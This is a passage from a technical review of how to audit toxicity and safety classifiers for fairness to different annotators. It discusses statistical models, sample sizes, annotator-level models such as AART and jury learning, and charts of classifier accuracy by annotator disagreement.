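Instead of resampling, an auditor can estimate the effects of annotators, items and groups in one model. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such models to safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. In simplified form,

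rating = overall average + annotator effect + conversation effect + group effects + remainder.

The model treats annotator effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread. It can therefore account for the chance that a group looks strict only because one very strict member rated hundreds of conversations.

Ratings varied almost as much between annotators (standard deviation 0.85) as between conversations (0.89), on a scale where the residual standard deviation is 1. These figures are logarithms of the entries in the published table, which appears to list exponentials. With demographics and their interactions in the model, the standard deviation between annotators was still 0.81. This means that if a typical member of a group has a 12% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a member who is one standard deviation stricter has a 36% chance.

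The models are Bayesian, so they produce a range of plausible values for each effect and a probability for each value. The researchers report the probability that an effect has a given direction, that it exceeds a negligible 0.05, and that it exceeds 0.30, which they call large. For the difference between men and women, these probabilities were 89%, 83% and 38%. They are more informative than a verdict of "not significant" because they show that a difference probably exists but may be small.

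Researchers can still overstate such results. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that Indigenous annotators with a high school education or less were 3.12 times more likely than White annotators to report unsafe content. Only ten annotators identified as Indigenous, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference and even with a small one in the opposite direction. The 3.12 is also the exponential of a probit coefficient, which is not a ratio of probabilities or odds.

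These models predict ratings. To audit a classifier, one could instead predict whether its output matches each annotation, and the group effects would then describe the performance gaps. However, the largest models took days to run without parallel computing, and fitting often fails to converge.

### How many annotators an audit needs

The table gives a rough guide to the number of annotators needed in each of two groups to detect a gap in accuracy between them. It assumes an average accuracy of 70%, a standard deviation of 10 points between people, and an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. It leaves out the uncertainty from sampling items.

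| True gap | 20 items per person | 100 items per person | Unlimited items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| 5 points | 126 | 76 | 63 |
| 2 points | 785 | 471 | 393 |

Having each person label more items reduces the standard error at first, but only adding people can bring it below the limit in the last column. With 1,000 annotations per group, the gap has a standard error of 4.9 points if ten people label 100 items each, and 2.4 points if 100 people label ten each. Homan and colleagues similarly recommend that, when money is short, each annotator label fewer items so that each item can have more annotators.

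Studies disagree more about how many people should judge each item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures, and that a fixed budget can be better spent on fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading the budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer. This held in all 15 budget settings tested, and the difference was significant in 14.

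The choice of measure probably explains much of this conflict. When Pandita and colleagues compared models by the full distribution of ratings on DICES-350, the smallest sufficient budgets used 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. For measures based on the most common answer, one rating per item was sometimes best. An auditor who scores a classifier against each person's own annotations can therefore spread the budget over many items, as long as enough different people take part, but group-level scoring needs several members of the group to rate every item.

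Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, estimate that at most 20 annotators per comment are needed to tell whether a trait such as gender explains polarised ratings. That total covers all groups, so a group that makes up 10% of the annotators would supply only two, and the paper's measure of polarisation is undefined for two people.

### Small groups and many comparisons

If an auditor tests 24 combinations of traits at the 5% level and no group truly differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.2% here, but this makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

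Picking out a striking case after seeing the data has the same effect as running many tests. Homan and colleagues introduce their study with a conversation about a "lynching tree", which 70% of 23 Black annotators and 36% of 25 White annotators called unsafe. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 7 to 60 percentage points. But among 350 conversations, chance alone could produce a handful of differences this large. The history of racist lynching is a good reason, independent of the ratings, to believe this difference is real.

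Searching over possible groupings is even riskier. In both DICES datasets, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could always find some group whose ratings of a comment were not polarised. Among dozens of annotators, at least three will almost always agree, so finding such a group is little evidence of what divides people. Their main test is stricter because it compares groups split by a trait such as gender with random groups of the same sizes.

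The *meval* tool (2025) gives every result a confidence interval and uses a special method for AUC in groups of 50 or fewer. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), ignoring sampling error causes both false alarms and missed harms, since an auditor may overlook a small but real gap in a large group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a "significant excess", the part of a gap that sampling error cannot plausibly explain. If a gap of 9 points has an interval from 3 to 15, the excess is 3 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. Averaging the excess over groups avoids counting noise as unfairness, but a very small group can have a large true gap and still add nothing to the average, so an excess of zero should not count as evidence of equal treatment.

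The same caution applies to ADR bands. Balayn tested whether the distribution of a classifier's accuracy on toxic annotations differed between bands. Of the 15 pairs of bands, nine differed significantly, and six still do after dividing the significance threshold by 15. Only one of the five neighbouring pairs differed significantly, even before that correction. For non-toxic annotations, no pair differed significantly. Half the weight in her unfairness score therefore goes to differences that may be mostly noise.

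### What to report with a gap

Auditors who report a gap should give the number of annotators, items and annotations in each group, and explain how they recruited the annotators and scored the classifier. They should include an interval that accounts for repeated annotators and shared items. They should also state how many groups they compared, whether they chose those groups in advance, and how large a gap the audit could reliably have detected.

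For example, a report might state that a classifier matched 71% of the annotations by 60 men and 66% of those by 60 women, who all judged the same comments. The gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 9 points from resampling both annotators and comments. This was one of six planned comparisons, and the gap is not significant after correcting for all six. Without that correction, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.6 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

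Others can check such a statement only if the dataset has disaggregated labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which studies how the choice of annotators affects evaluations, could not apply its analysis to two of its four datasets because the annotators' identities had been discarded.

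## Whether modelling each annotator narrows the gaps

Developers can also use disaggregated labels to train an annotator-level model, which predicts how a particular annotator would label an item. A platform could then show each user the output predicted for them, or combine the predictions for many people into one decision. Most evaluations test how well these models predict individuals' labels, so they provide little evidence about whether the combined decision is fairer.

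### One output per annotator

The most direct method is to train a separate classifier for each annotator, but many annotators supply too little data for this. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested a "multi-task" model in which all annotators share a text encoder (BERT) and each has a small output layer. The encoder turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, which each output layer weighs in its own way. The encoder trains on every annotation, but each output layer trains only on its own annotator's.

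The dataset contained 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. A majority vote among the multi-task model's 18 outputs gave one label per post. These labels had an F1 score of 59.5% against the annotators' majority vote, compared with 57.3% for a classifier trained on majority votes and 53.5% for 18 separate classifiers. However, the multi-task model flagged about a quarter fewer posts than the majority-vote classifier. It wrongly flagged fewer posts, but it also missed more of what the majority considered hate speech, with a true positive rate of 60% compared with 69%.

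The multi-task model had an F1 score of 63.2% against individual annotations. The researchers did not score the majority-vote classifier in the same way, so the experiment does not show that the multi-task model predicted dissenters' labels any better.

The design also works less well when some annotators have labelled few examples. In a dataset of emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had each supplied fewer than 1,000 training annotations, and some of the 29 had no positive examples of an emotion. With everyone included, the multi-task model beat the majority-vote classifier on two of six emotions. Without those 29 annotators it did better on four, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Excluding them is a poor solution if the purpose is to include more opinions.

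*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a compromise that groups annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster instead of each person. Clustering predicted labels better than both majority-vote training and individual models, and it needs fewer outputs than individual models. But members of a cluster share a prediction, so the model may still poorly predict the labels of someone who often disagrees with the rest of their cluster.

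### Learned annotator embeddings

Another way to help occasional annotators is to give everyone the same output layer and represent each person by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version called AART, which adds the annotator's embedding *f*(*a*) to the text's embedding *e*(*x*) and passes the sum to a classification layer. The training loss includes a penalty that keeps the annotator embeddings small and a term that pulls together the embeddings of people who gave the same text the same label.

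Adding the embeddings has a consequence that the researchers do not discuss. With two labels and a single linear classification layer, the score for "toxic" is

*w* · (*e*(*x*) + *f*(*a*)) + *c* = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *c* + *w* · *f*(*a*),

where *w* and *c* are the same for everyone. The last term depends on the annotator but not on the text. AART can therefore learn that one person is stricter than another, but it ranks all texts in the same order for both. If two people object to equally many comments but to different ones, AART cannot represent the difference. The multi-task model can, because each person has their own version of *w*, but it must estimate hundreds of weights from that person's annotations.

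Mokhberian and colleagues added artificial annotators who always agreed with the majority and others who always contradicted it, and the two groups' embeddings ended up far apart. This shows that the embeddings contain information about dissent, but not that AART can predict the dissenters' labels. If the classification layer is linear, AART can't predict them, because contradicting the majority every time would require reversing the model's ranking of the texts.

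### Gaps for dissenters and occasional annotators

The same researchers measured whether AART and the multi-task model narrow performance gaps. They compared the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority vote against everyone else, and did the same for the quarter who had contributed the fewest annotations. They label the results "statistical parity", another name for demographic parity, but their description shows that they compared accuracy. A value of 0.14 in the table therefore means a performance gap of 14 percentage points.

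| Dataset | Annotators compared with the rest | Majority-vote classifier | Multi-task model | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Furthest from the majority | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Irony | Furthest from the majority | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Racial bias in toxicity | Furthest from the majority | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Offensive tweets | Fewest annotations | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Irony | Fewest annotations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
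| Racial bias in toxicity | Fewest annotations | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both annotator-level models halved the gap for dissenters on the offensive tweets and reduced it even more on the racial bias data. The change on irony was about the size of the variation between runs. When the researchers grouped people by number of annotations, the multi-task model had by far the largest gap on the offensive tweets, which had 819 annotators averaging only 60 annotations each. AART's gap on those tweets was twice that of the majority-vote classifier, although Mokhberian and colleagues describe AART as more equitable than both alternatives on this comparison.

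A gap can also narrow while the model gets worse at predicting people's labels. On the offensive tweets, the multi-task model had a higher F1 score than the majority-vote classifier over all annotations together (74.2% against 72.0%), but a lower average when F1 was calculated for each person separately (61.9% against 66.8%). The two measures can disagree because people who label a lot dominate the first, whereas everyone counts equally in the second. The multi-task model's per-person average was lower than the majority-vote classifier's on all three datasets. AART improved both measures on all three, so it is less likely that its gaps narrowed only because predictions got worse for the better-served groups.

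Auditors need the model's predictions for each person to check this. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) could not report the per-person average for one earlier model because its developers had not released those predictions.

Some of the improvement for dissenters may come from predicting the labels of careless annotators. Someone who always clicks "not offensive" will often disagree with the majority on a dataset of disputed tweets, and AART can predict that person's labels perfectly by learning a very lenient threshold. This narrows the measured gap even though the model has not captured anyone's opinion. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not separate noise from real disagreement.

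Lowmanstone and colleagues tested many algorithms that model each annotator and still found larger errors for dissenters. They found no clear effect of how much a person had labelled, so the multi-task model's difficulty with occasional annotators may not extend to most other designs.

### What demographics add to a person's history

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) gives a model both kinds of information. The model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups in a network originally designed for recommender systems. The network multiplies features together, so unlike AART, it can learn that an annotator is strict about some subjects and lenient about others.

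They trained it on the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues and tested it on 5,000 comments that the annotators in the training data had not rated. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The alternative model makes one prediction per comment for everyone.

| Annotators | One prediction per comment | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
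| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The difference between the best-served and worst-served racial groups fell from 0.29 to 0.08. The error fell for every group, so levelling down cannot explain the result. This is stronger evidence than AART provides of a narrower demographic gap, although it concerns personal predictions.

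Most of the improvement came from knowing who the annotator was. A version with demographics but no individual identities had an error of 0.81. Adding identities reduced the error by another 0.20, about twice as much as demographics had. Much of that reduction may come from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues point out that Kumar and colleagues had already made far more accurate predictions by shifting a standard classifier's score up or down by a fixed amount for each annotator.

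Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics still help when a model already includes each annotator's identity. They extended the multi-task model with a layer for each demographic group and trained it on labels from 5,002 people in the same survey. As a control, they randomly assigned people to groups of the same sizes. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random groups or over the model with no group layers. This does not contradict the jury learning results, because Gordon and colleagues did not test their model with identities alone.

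The group layers also left the gap between men and women almost unchanged. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 68.0% for men and 62.2% for women without the layers, and 67.7% and 62.3% with them. The researchers warn against comparing groups, because men and women mostly rated different comments. But with more than 2,000 people in each group, differences in the comments probably do not explain the whole gap, which is more than five points.

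In 2025, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues obtained similar results in *Beyond Demographics* with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, on five tasks, including offensiveness and chatbot safety. They trained it on texts preceded by the annotator's age, gender, race and education, by an identification number, or by both. Demographics improved predictions somewhat and the number improved them much more, but both together were no better than the number alone. Demographics helped mainly when nobody else had the same combination of traits, so that the traits identified the annotator as the number did.

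Neither kind of information helped for people who were not in the training data. This is a serious limitation, because most of a platform's users have never annotated anything. A platform could ask new users to label some comments, but a few labels give only a rough idea of a person's opinions. If someone objects to 30% of comments, an estimate of that rate from 20 labels has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. It is even harder to tell from 20 labels which kinds of comment the person finds toxic.

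Demographics can still matter to a group's overall judgement. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. The best guess for any member of either group is "not toxic", so knowing someone's group doesn't change the prediction for that person. But if a platform hides comments that at least 35% of a group find toxic, it would hide this one based on the first group's judgements and keep it based on the second's.

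### Demographic-aware experts and synthetic annotations

How much demographics help may also depend on how the model uses them. Xu and colleagues' model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each rating, a gate selects two or three experts based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics, and the model combines their outputs. This lets the experts specialise in how different groups judge text.

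DEM-MoE had smaller errors than every alternative tested, including jury learning and a fine-tuned Llama model, in every demographic category of the toxicity survey and in all but one category of two other datasets (offensiveness, and ratings of doctors' communication). It did worse than Llama on chatbot safety, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly.

Only 40% of annotators in the toxicity survey appeared in both the training and test data, so DEM-MoE may have helped with annotators it had not seen in training. But the average errors include both seen and unseen annotators, and the alternatives differ from DEM-MoE in more than their use of demographics. Errors can also shrink in every category without the gaps between groups shrinking.

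Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.40 between a group's error and its number of annotations, which they take as evidence that the model benefits from more data. But a positive correlation would mean that groups with more annotations tended to have larger errors, so either the sign or the interpretation seems to be wrong.

Many groups have few real annotations, so the researchers also used language models to simulate ratings from people with given demographics. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate overall, but on two of the five datasets it did worse than predicting the dataset's average rating every time. On politeness, for instance, its average error was 0.93, against 0.85 for the constant prediction.

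Training DEM-MoE on a mixture of real and synthetic ratings helped with offensiveness and chatbot safety but not with doctors' communication. Ratings from randomly chosen simulated annotators helped more than ratings from a set chosen to represent different viewpoints. The benefit may therefore have come from more training data rather than better coverage of neglected opinions.

One of the training methods gives synthetic ratings more weight when they represent a rare group. This addresses the shortage of data, but it also gives synthetic ratings the most influence where there are the fewest real ratings to check them against. Xu and colleagues warn that synthetic ratings can stereotype groups, and advise using them sparingly and never as a replacement for human judgement.

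### From predicted opinions to one decision

Even if an annotator-level model predicts every annotator's labels perfectly, it may not change the final decision. If a platform takes a majority vote of the predictions, it gets the same result as a majority vote of the annotators' own labels, which excludes dissenters. Two groups' combined accuracy still cannot exceed 2 − *d*.

When Mokhberian and colleagues combined each model's predictions by majority vote, AART, the multi-task model and the majority-vote classifier reproduced the real majority label about equally well. On the offensive tweets, their F1 scores were between 78.6% and 79.7%. The halved gap for dissenters therefore applies to a system that makes a separate prediction for each annotator. A platform that combined those predictions by majority vote would probably lose most of that benefit.

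Standard evaluations can miss this distinction. The main measure in the competition described by Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) compared the predicted share of annotators choosing each label with the actual share. Two models can predict the same share while attributing the dissent to different people. One entry, *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), used a multi-task model to predict each annotator's labels and did not beat an ordinary BERT classifier on this measure. Its developers still preferred their model because it could be used to amplify minority views.

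The competition's 2025 edition also scored predictions for individual annotators, but the organisers' report, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, says the usefulness of modelling individuals or groups needs further thought. *Beyond Consensus* criticises research on fairness in these models for mostly describing differences in performance without arguing for what a fair model should achieve.

Jury learning requires developers to decide whose opinions count by specifying the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The model then draws 100 juries of 12 annotators with that make-up, averages the 12 predicted ratings in each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

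Suppose members of group A would rate a comment 0.5 on average, members of group B would rate it 2, and a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic. If B has *n* of the 12 seats, the expected rating is

(0.5(12 − *n*) + 2*n*)/12 = 0.5 + 0.125*n*.

The jury labels the comment toxic if B has at least four seats. If the jury matched the dataset, a group that supplied a twelfth of the annotations would have only one seat, and the comment would stay up.

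Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and analysed the choices of 16, because the other two had misunderstood one of the options. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original data, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. The conventional model, which makes one prediction per comment, was worse at predicting people drawn from these juries (average error 1.05) than annotators in general (0.90). With jury learning, the average error for people drawn from the juries was 0.62.

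On average, the juries' decisions differed from the conventional classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and these comments were more divisive than the rest. The researchers attribute the changes to the more diverse juries, but the comparison also changed the model. Running jury learning with a panel that matched the original annotators would show how many decisions changed because of the moderators' choices.

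Changed decisions are also not necessarily fairer. The study did not measure whether the new decisions agreed more often with previously neglected groups. Gordon and colleagues say that their method concerns a fair procedure and does not guarantee fair outcomes. For example, the classifier would be racist if its developer selected racist jurors.

### Giving priority to the targeted group

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) tests a decision rule that favours the people a post is about. Its model, SAJ-MTL, predicts how each racial group of annotators would judge a post about a given racial group. It needs no individual identities, so it protects privacy better than jury learning and does not depend on a user's history.

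The model has one output layer for each annotator group and one for each target group, and it adds the two relevant outputs. With four groups of each kind, it needs eight output layers instead of one for each of the 16 combinations. This also helps with sparse data, since some combinations account for only about 1% of the annotations.

The decision rule comes into play only after training. For a post about group *t*, the model chooses the label *y* with the highest value of

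Σ<sub>a</sub> π(*a*, *t*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *t*),

where π(*a*, *t*) is the weight of annotator group *a*, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the predicted probabilities that Asian, Black, Latinx and White annotators would call a post about Asian people toxic are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With equal weights, the average is 0.48 and the post stays up. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the targeted group, which would raise the figure to 0.7 and remove the post.

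The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates among the groups. The table shows results on a hate speech dataset. The last column gives the same measurement when a classifier guesses the target group, as a deployed system would usually have to do.

| Model | Asian | Black | Latinx | White | Gap | Gap with guessed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
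| SAJ-MTL | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Annotator's group added to the text | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Target group only | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

SAJ-MTL narrowed the gap while raising the rate for every group. Its precision (the share of flagged posts that are toxic) was also higher, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more posts. The rule follows the targeted group's predicted judgement, so these results concern the final decision, unlike most of the evidence for AART and jury learning.

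The comparison favours models that distinguish between annotator groups. White annotators supplied 76% of the annotations, so a model that is given only the target group mostly learns White people's judgements. If the researchers then score it against the targeted group's own labels, some of its errors reflect disagreement between the two groups. That supports modelling annotator groups, but only for a platform that has already decided to put the targeted group first.

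The gaps are also less certain than they look, because the published margins of about 0.01 measure variation between training runs and leave out sampling error. Asian annotators supplied only 621 annotations of posts about Asian people, and about a fifth of the posts were in the test set. If 50 of those test annotations were "toxic", the true positive rate of 0.53 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

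The gap was 0.17 whether the researchers trained the model on every annotation, which preserves disagreement within groups, or on a single label for each annotator group. The model trained on every annotation predicted labels slightly better. A Black annotator who disagrees with most Black annotators can still be outvoted at the decision stage.

When one group gets all the weight, misidentifying a post's target makes the system follow the wrong group's judgement. The target classifier recognised 87% of posts about Black people but only 77% of those about White people. Gupta and colleagues caution that better modelling does not guarantee fairness, and that someone could choose weights that favour an already privileged group. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues similarly warn that developers could use the multi-task model to identify the annotators who disagree most with the majority and reduce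 their influence, which might exclude those people even more than a majority vote does.

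## Charts that show which annotators a classifier fails

Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can fail different people. Charts can show who those people are, but they can also hide an inequality or suggest one that does not exist. Balayn tried several kinds of chart in her thesis at Delft University of Technology, and some of them failed in informative ways.

### The histogram of disagreement rates

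To draw this chart, an auditor computes each annotator's ADR, divides the range of values into equal intervals, and draws a bar for the share of annotators in each interval. The chart shows how many of the annotators whose annotations will be used to test the classifier often dissent, and it doesn't depend on the classifier itself.

The chart's shape depends on choices the auditor makes before drawing it, such as the number of answer options. When Balayn kept the five-point scale of the Wikipedia data, the average ADR was about five times as high as with two classes. On the five-point scale, someone who answers "toxic" when most people answer "very toxic" counts as disagreeing with the majority.

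The auditor also had to decide which annotators to exclude. She removed up to 300 of those with the lowest CrowdTruth scores and redrew the histogram at each stage. The five-point version barely changed, but the two-class version shifted towards more disagreement and stabilised after she had removed about 50 annotators.

The size of that shift is suspicious. Before the removal, most annotators seemed to agree with the majority vote. Afterwards, only about a tenth always did, and the typical annotator dissented about 15% of the time. But removing 50 of 4,301 annotators can take at most 50 people out of the bar at zero disagreement. It can also flip some close votes, but these would affect only a small part of any annotator's work.

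A simple check for such charts is that ADR, averaged over all annotations, must equal the average share of dissenters per comment. The thesis reports average agreement of 92% on a comment, so the average ADR should be about 8%, unless people who annotated little dissented far more than the rest. The histogram drawn after spammers were removed implies an average of roughly 15%, so something else probably changed between the two versions.

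Balayn also drew a histogram for each of the 25 largest combinations of age, gender and education. They looked alike. In most of them, more than half the people always agreed with the majority vote, and about 20% dissented on a tenth or more of their comments. She concluded that no demographic category as a whole opposes the majority. However, the histograms show only how often people dissent, so they can be identical for two groups even if one dissents by calling more comments toxic and the other by calling fewer toxic.

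### The histogram of accuracy per annotator

A second histogram shows the share of annotators at each level of classifier accuracy. The auditor calculates accuracy for each annotator by comparing the classifier's outputs with that person's own annotations. If the classifier were equally accurate for every annotator, the histogram would have a single bar, whether that accuracy was high or low.

Balayn overlaid the histograms of two classifiers, one trained on majority votes and one on separate annotations with demographics. She drew four versions, one each for overall accuracy, accuracy on toxic annotations, accuracy on non-toxic annotations, and F1. Both classifiers had very high accuracy for many people and very low accuracy for many others. The majority-vote classifier had slightly taller bars at the low end, but she found that "the comparison is not clear".

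Chance may have produced much of the spread in accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of matching any annotator's toxic annotation, and each annotator has five toxic annotations in the test set. Then 17% of annotators will have an accuracy of 100%, and 16% will have an accuracy of 40% or less. The histogram will look very unequal even though the classifier treats all annotators equally. With 100 toxic annotations each, about 95% of annotators would have an accuracy between 61% and 79%. An auditor can draw the spread expected from chance behind the real bars to show how much inequality remains to be explained.

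Overlaid histograms also do not show whether two classifiers fail the same people. A scatter plot with one point per annotator and one classifier's accuracy on each axis would. Annotators whom both classifiers fail would appear in the lower left corner, and those who gain from switching classifiers would lie on one side of the diagonal.

The thesis includes similar histograms with comments in place of annotators. In the histograms for each class, about as many comments have an accuracy of 0% as of 100%. These extremes are unavoidable for a classifier with one output per comment, because it is right about either all of a comment's toxic annotations or none of them, so they are not evidence of whether the classifier is fair.

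*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) scores the worst-off 10% of annotators separately, which draws attention to people whom an average hides. In one dataset, however, annotators disagreed so much that the worst-off always contradicted the single label derived from the model's prediction. Their score was therefore always at its minimum and could not be used to compare models. The worst-off group also includes people who were merely unlucky. In the example with five annotations each, the bottom tenth would score 40% or less by chance alone.

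### The plot of performance by ADR band

Averaging over the people in an ADR band removes much of this noise. The auditor plots accuracy against ADR band, with one line for each classifier. Each line's slope shows how quickly accuracy falls as people dissent more.

Balayn and colleagues displayed accuracy by band for their two classifiers alongside an imaginary perfect classifier with an accuracy of 1 in every band. This shows how far each classifier is from the ideal, but no classifier that gives one output per comment can reach that ideal. A classifier that always outputs the majority vote is a more informative reference. With two labels, its accuracy falls from 1 at an ADR of 0 to 0.5 at an ADR of 0.5.

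Random errors flatten a classifier's line by lowering its left end, but they leave accuracy at 0.5 on the far right. They therefore can't explain a line that rises above the majority vote's line on the right, where the classifier predicts dissenters' labels more accurately than copying the majority vote would.

A band's average can still hide differences between its members. Plotting each annotator as a faint dot behind the line would reveal them.

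### The heatmap of bands, models and classes

A heatmap is a grid that shows performance by colour. Usually each row is a band and each column is a model, and an auditor can split the columns by class. It fits many models into a small space, but readers judge shades less precisely than the height of a line. Printing the number in each cell solves this.

The table is a heatmap without the colours. It compares two imaginary models across three ADR bands.

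| ADR band | Share of annotations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| High | 10% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| All annotations | 100% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation across bands | | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish between the models, because B's losses and gains cancel out. B is five points worse in the largest band, which costs it three points overall. It gains 1.5 of them back in the medium band and 1.5 in the high band. (The deviations are 0.18 and 0.08 with the sample formula that the thesis uses.)

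The first Delft heatmaps had a column for each performance measure. Accuracy fell steadily as annotators dissented more, but the other measures changed less regularly from band to band. Balayn then put the two classifiers on one heatmap so they would share a colour scale. Measured by accuracy, the classifier with demographics looked fairer because it performed more equally across the bands. The thesis is unclear about where that classifier did better. According to the text, it was in the middle bands, but according to the caption, it was in two overlapping ADR ranges (0 to 0.23 and 0.13 to 0.39).

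When she plotted true positive and true negative rates separately, the result changed, and the classifier trained on majority votes seemed better. According to the caption, the pattern reversed for the true positive rate. She concluded that the choice of measure should depend on the model's aim. That is reasonable if developers choose the measure in advance, but a developer who has already seen both heatmaps can choose the one that makes the classifier look better.

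The reversal may also depend on the test data. Another result in the thesis comes from data resampled by ambiguity. There, one version of the classifier with demographics matched more toxic annotations than the majority-vote classifier (64% compared with 62%) but fewer non-toxic ones (74% compared with 76%).

Splitting by class can also reveal a difference that overall accuracy hides. The two classifiers looked the same in the heatmap that grouped annotations by popularity, but separating the classes showed that the classifier with demographics had slightly higher accuracy on toxic annotations, both popular and unpopular.

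A heatmap's rows can represent demographic groups instead of ADR bands. Balayn and Bozzon used such a heatmap to identify the groups for which a classifier needed more training data. They warn that a classifier can appear unbiased if the test data lack some of the groups. A blank row labelled "no data" would at least show which groups are missing.

### The plot of sensitivity against specificity

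Plotting sensitivity (the true positive rate) against specificity (the true negative rate) shows the two kinds of error separately. Binns and colleagues drew one panel for each set of test labels (men's, women's and a balanced mix). Each point represents a classifier trained on men's labels, women's labels or a mix.

Comparing points within a panel shows the effect of the training labels, while comparing panels shows whose judgements are harder to reproduce, in this case women's. Classifiers trained on labels from both genders had the highest sensitivity in all three panels, even when the test labels came from only one gender. This may be because the mix draws on more people than either gender alone, which would make its average labels less noisy, rather than because it represents both genders.

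A point's position also depends on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a comment. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the points for two classifiers can be far apart even when both rank comments equally well. Plotting each classifier's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold would show whether one is better for a group.

The axes can also mislead, because equal distances on the sensitivity and specificity axes rarely represent equal numbers of comments. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, one percentage point of sensitivity is one comment and one point of specificity is nine. A gap in specificity that looks small can mean many wrongly removed comments.

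### The matrix of agreement

In this chart, the same groups are both the rows and the columns, and each cell shows how much two of them agree, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, drew one for nine classifiers run on three million YouTube comments about American news videos. Only a few pairs had moderate agreement (a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60). About 17.5% of the comments were flagged by just one of the nine, so whether a platform removed them would depend on which classifier it used.

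They also compared Democrats, Republicans and Independents. About 20 people, including at least six from each group, judged each of 2,310 comments. Democrats and Independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43. Every pair of political groups agreed more with each other than any group did with any of the classifiers. A matrix that includes both classifiers and groups can therefore show which group a classifier resembles most, and how closely.

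These kappas compare one combined verdict per group, so they hide disagreement within each group. A vote among six or seven people is also noisy, and noise lowers agreement between groups that hold the same views. The diagonal of the matrix normally contains only 1s, because every group agrees perfectly with itself. An auditor could show these effects by replacing each 1 with the agreement between two random halves of the group. If two halves of the Democrats agreed no better than Democrats and Independents did, the matrix would be no evidence that the two groups differ.

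The rows can also be individual annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* shows a matrix of this kind for 11 people who labelled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, and uses it to sort them into clusters of three, three and five. The method needs no demographic data, but it sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators on any item, which was three. It would have produced three clusters even if all the annotators had shared one point of view, so the clusters are not evidence of three perspectives.

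Matrices of individuals also become unmanageable in large datasets. The 4,301 Wikipedia annotators form 9.2 million pairs. With about 371 annotations per person and ten per comment, the average pair shares less than one comment, so most cells would be empty.

For larger datasets, Mokhberian and colleagues offer an alternative, a map with one point per annotator. Each point's position comes from the annotator's embedding, compressed from hundreds of dimensions to two, and its colour shows how often the annotator agrees with the majority. Annotators who often disagree with the majority tend to lie apart from the rest. The compression distorts distances, so annotators whose points are close together do not necessarily think alike. An auditor could instead colour the points by the classifier's accuracy for each annotator to see whether the people it fails are close together.

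### Rules for drawing the charts

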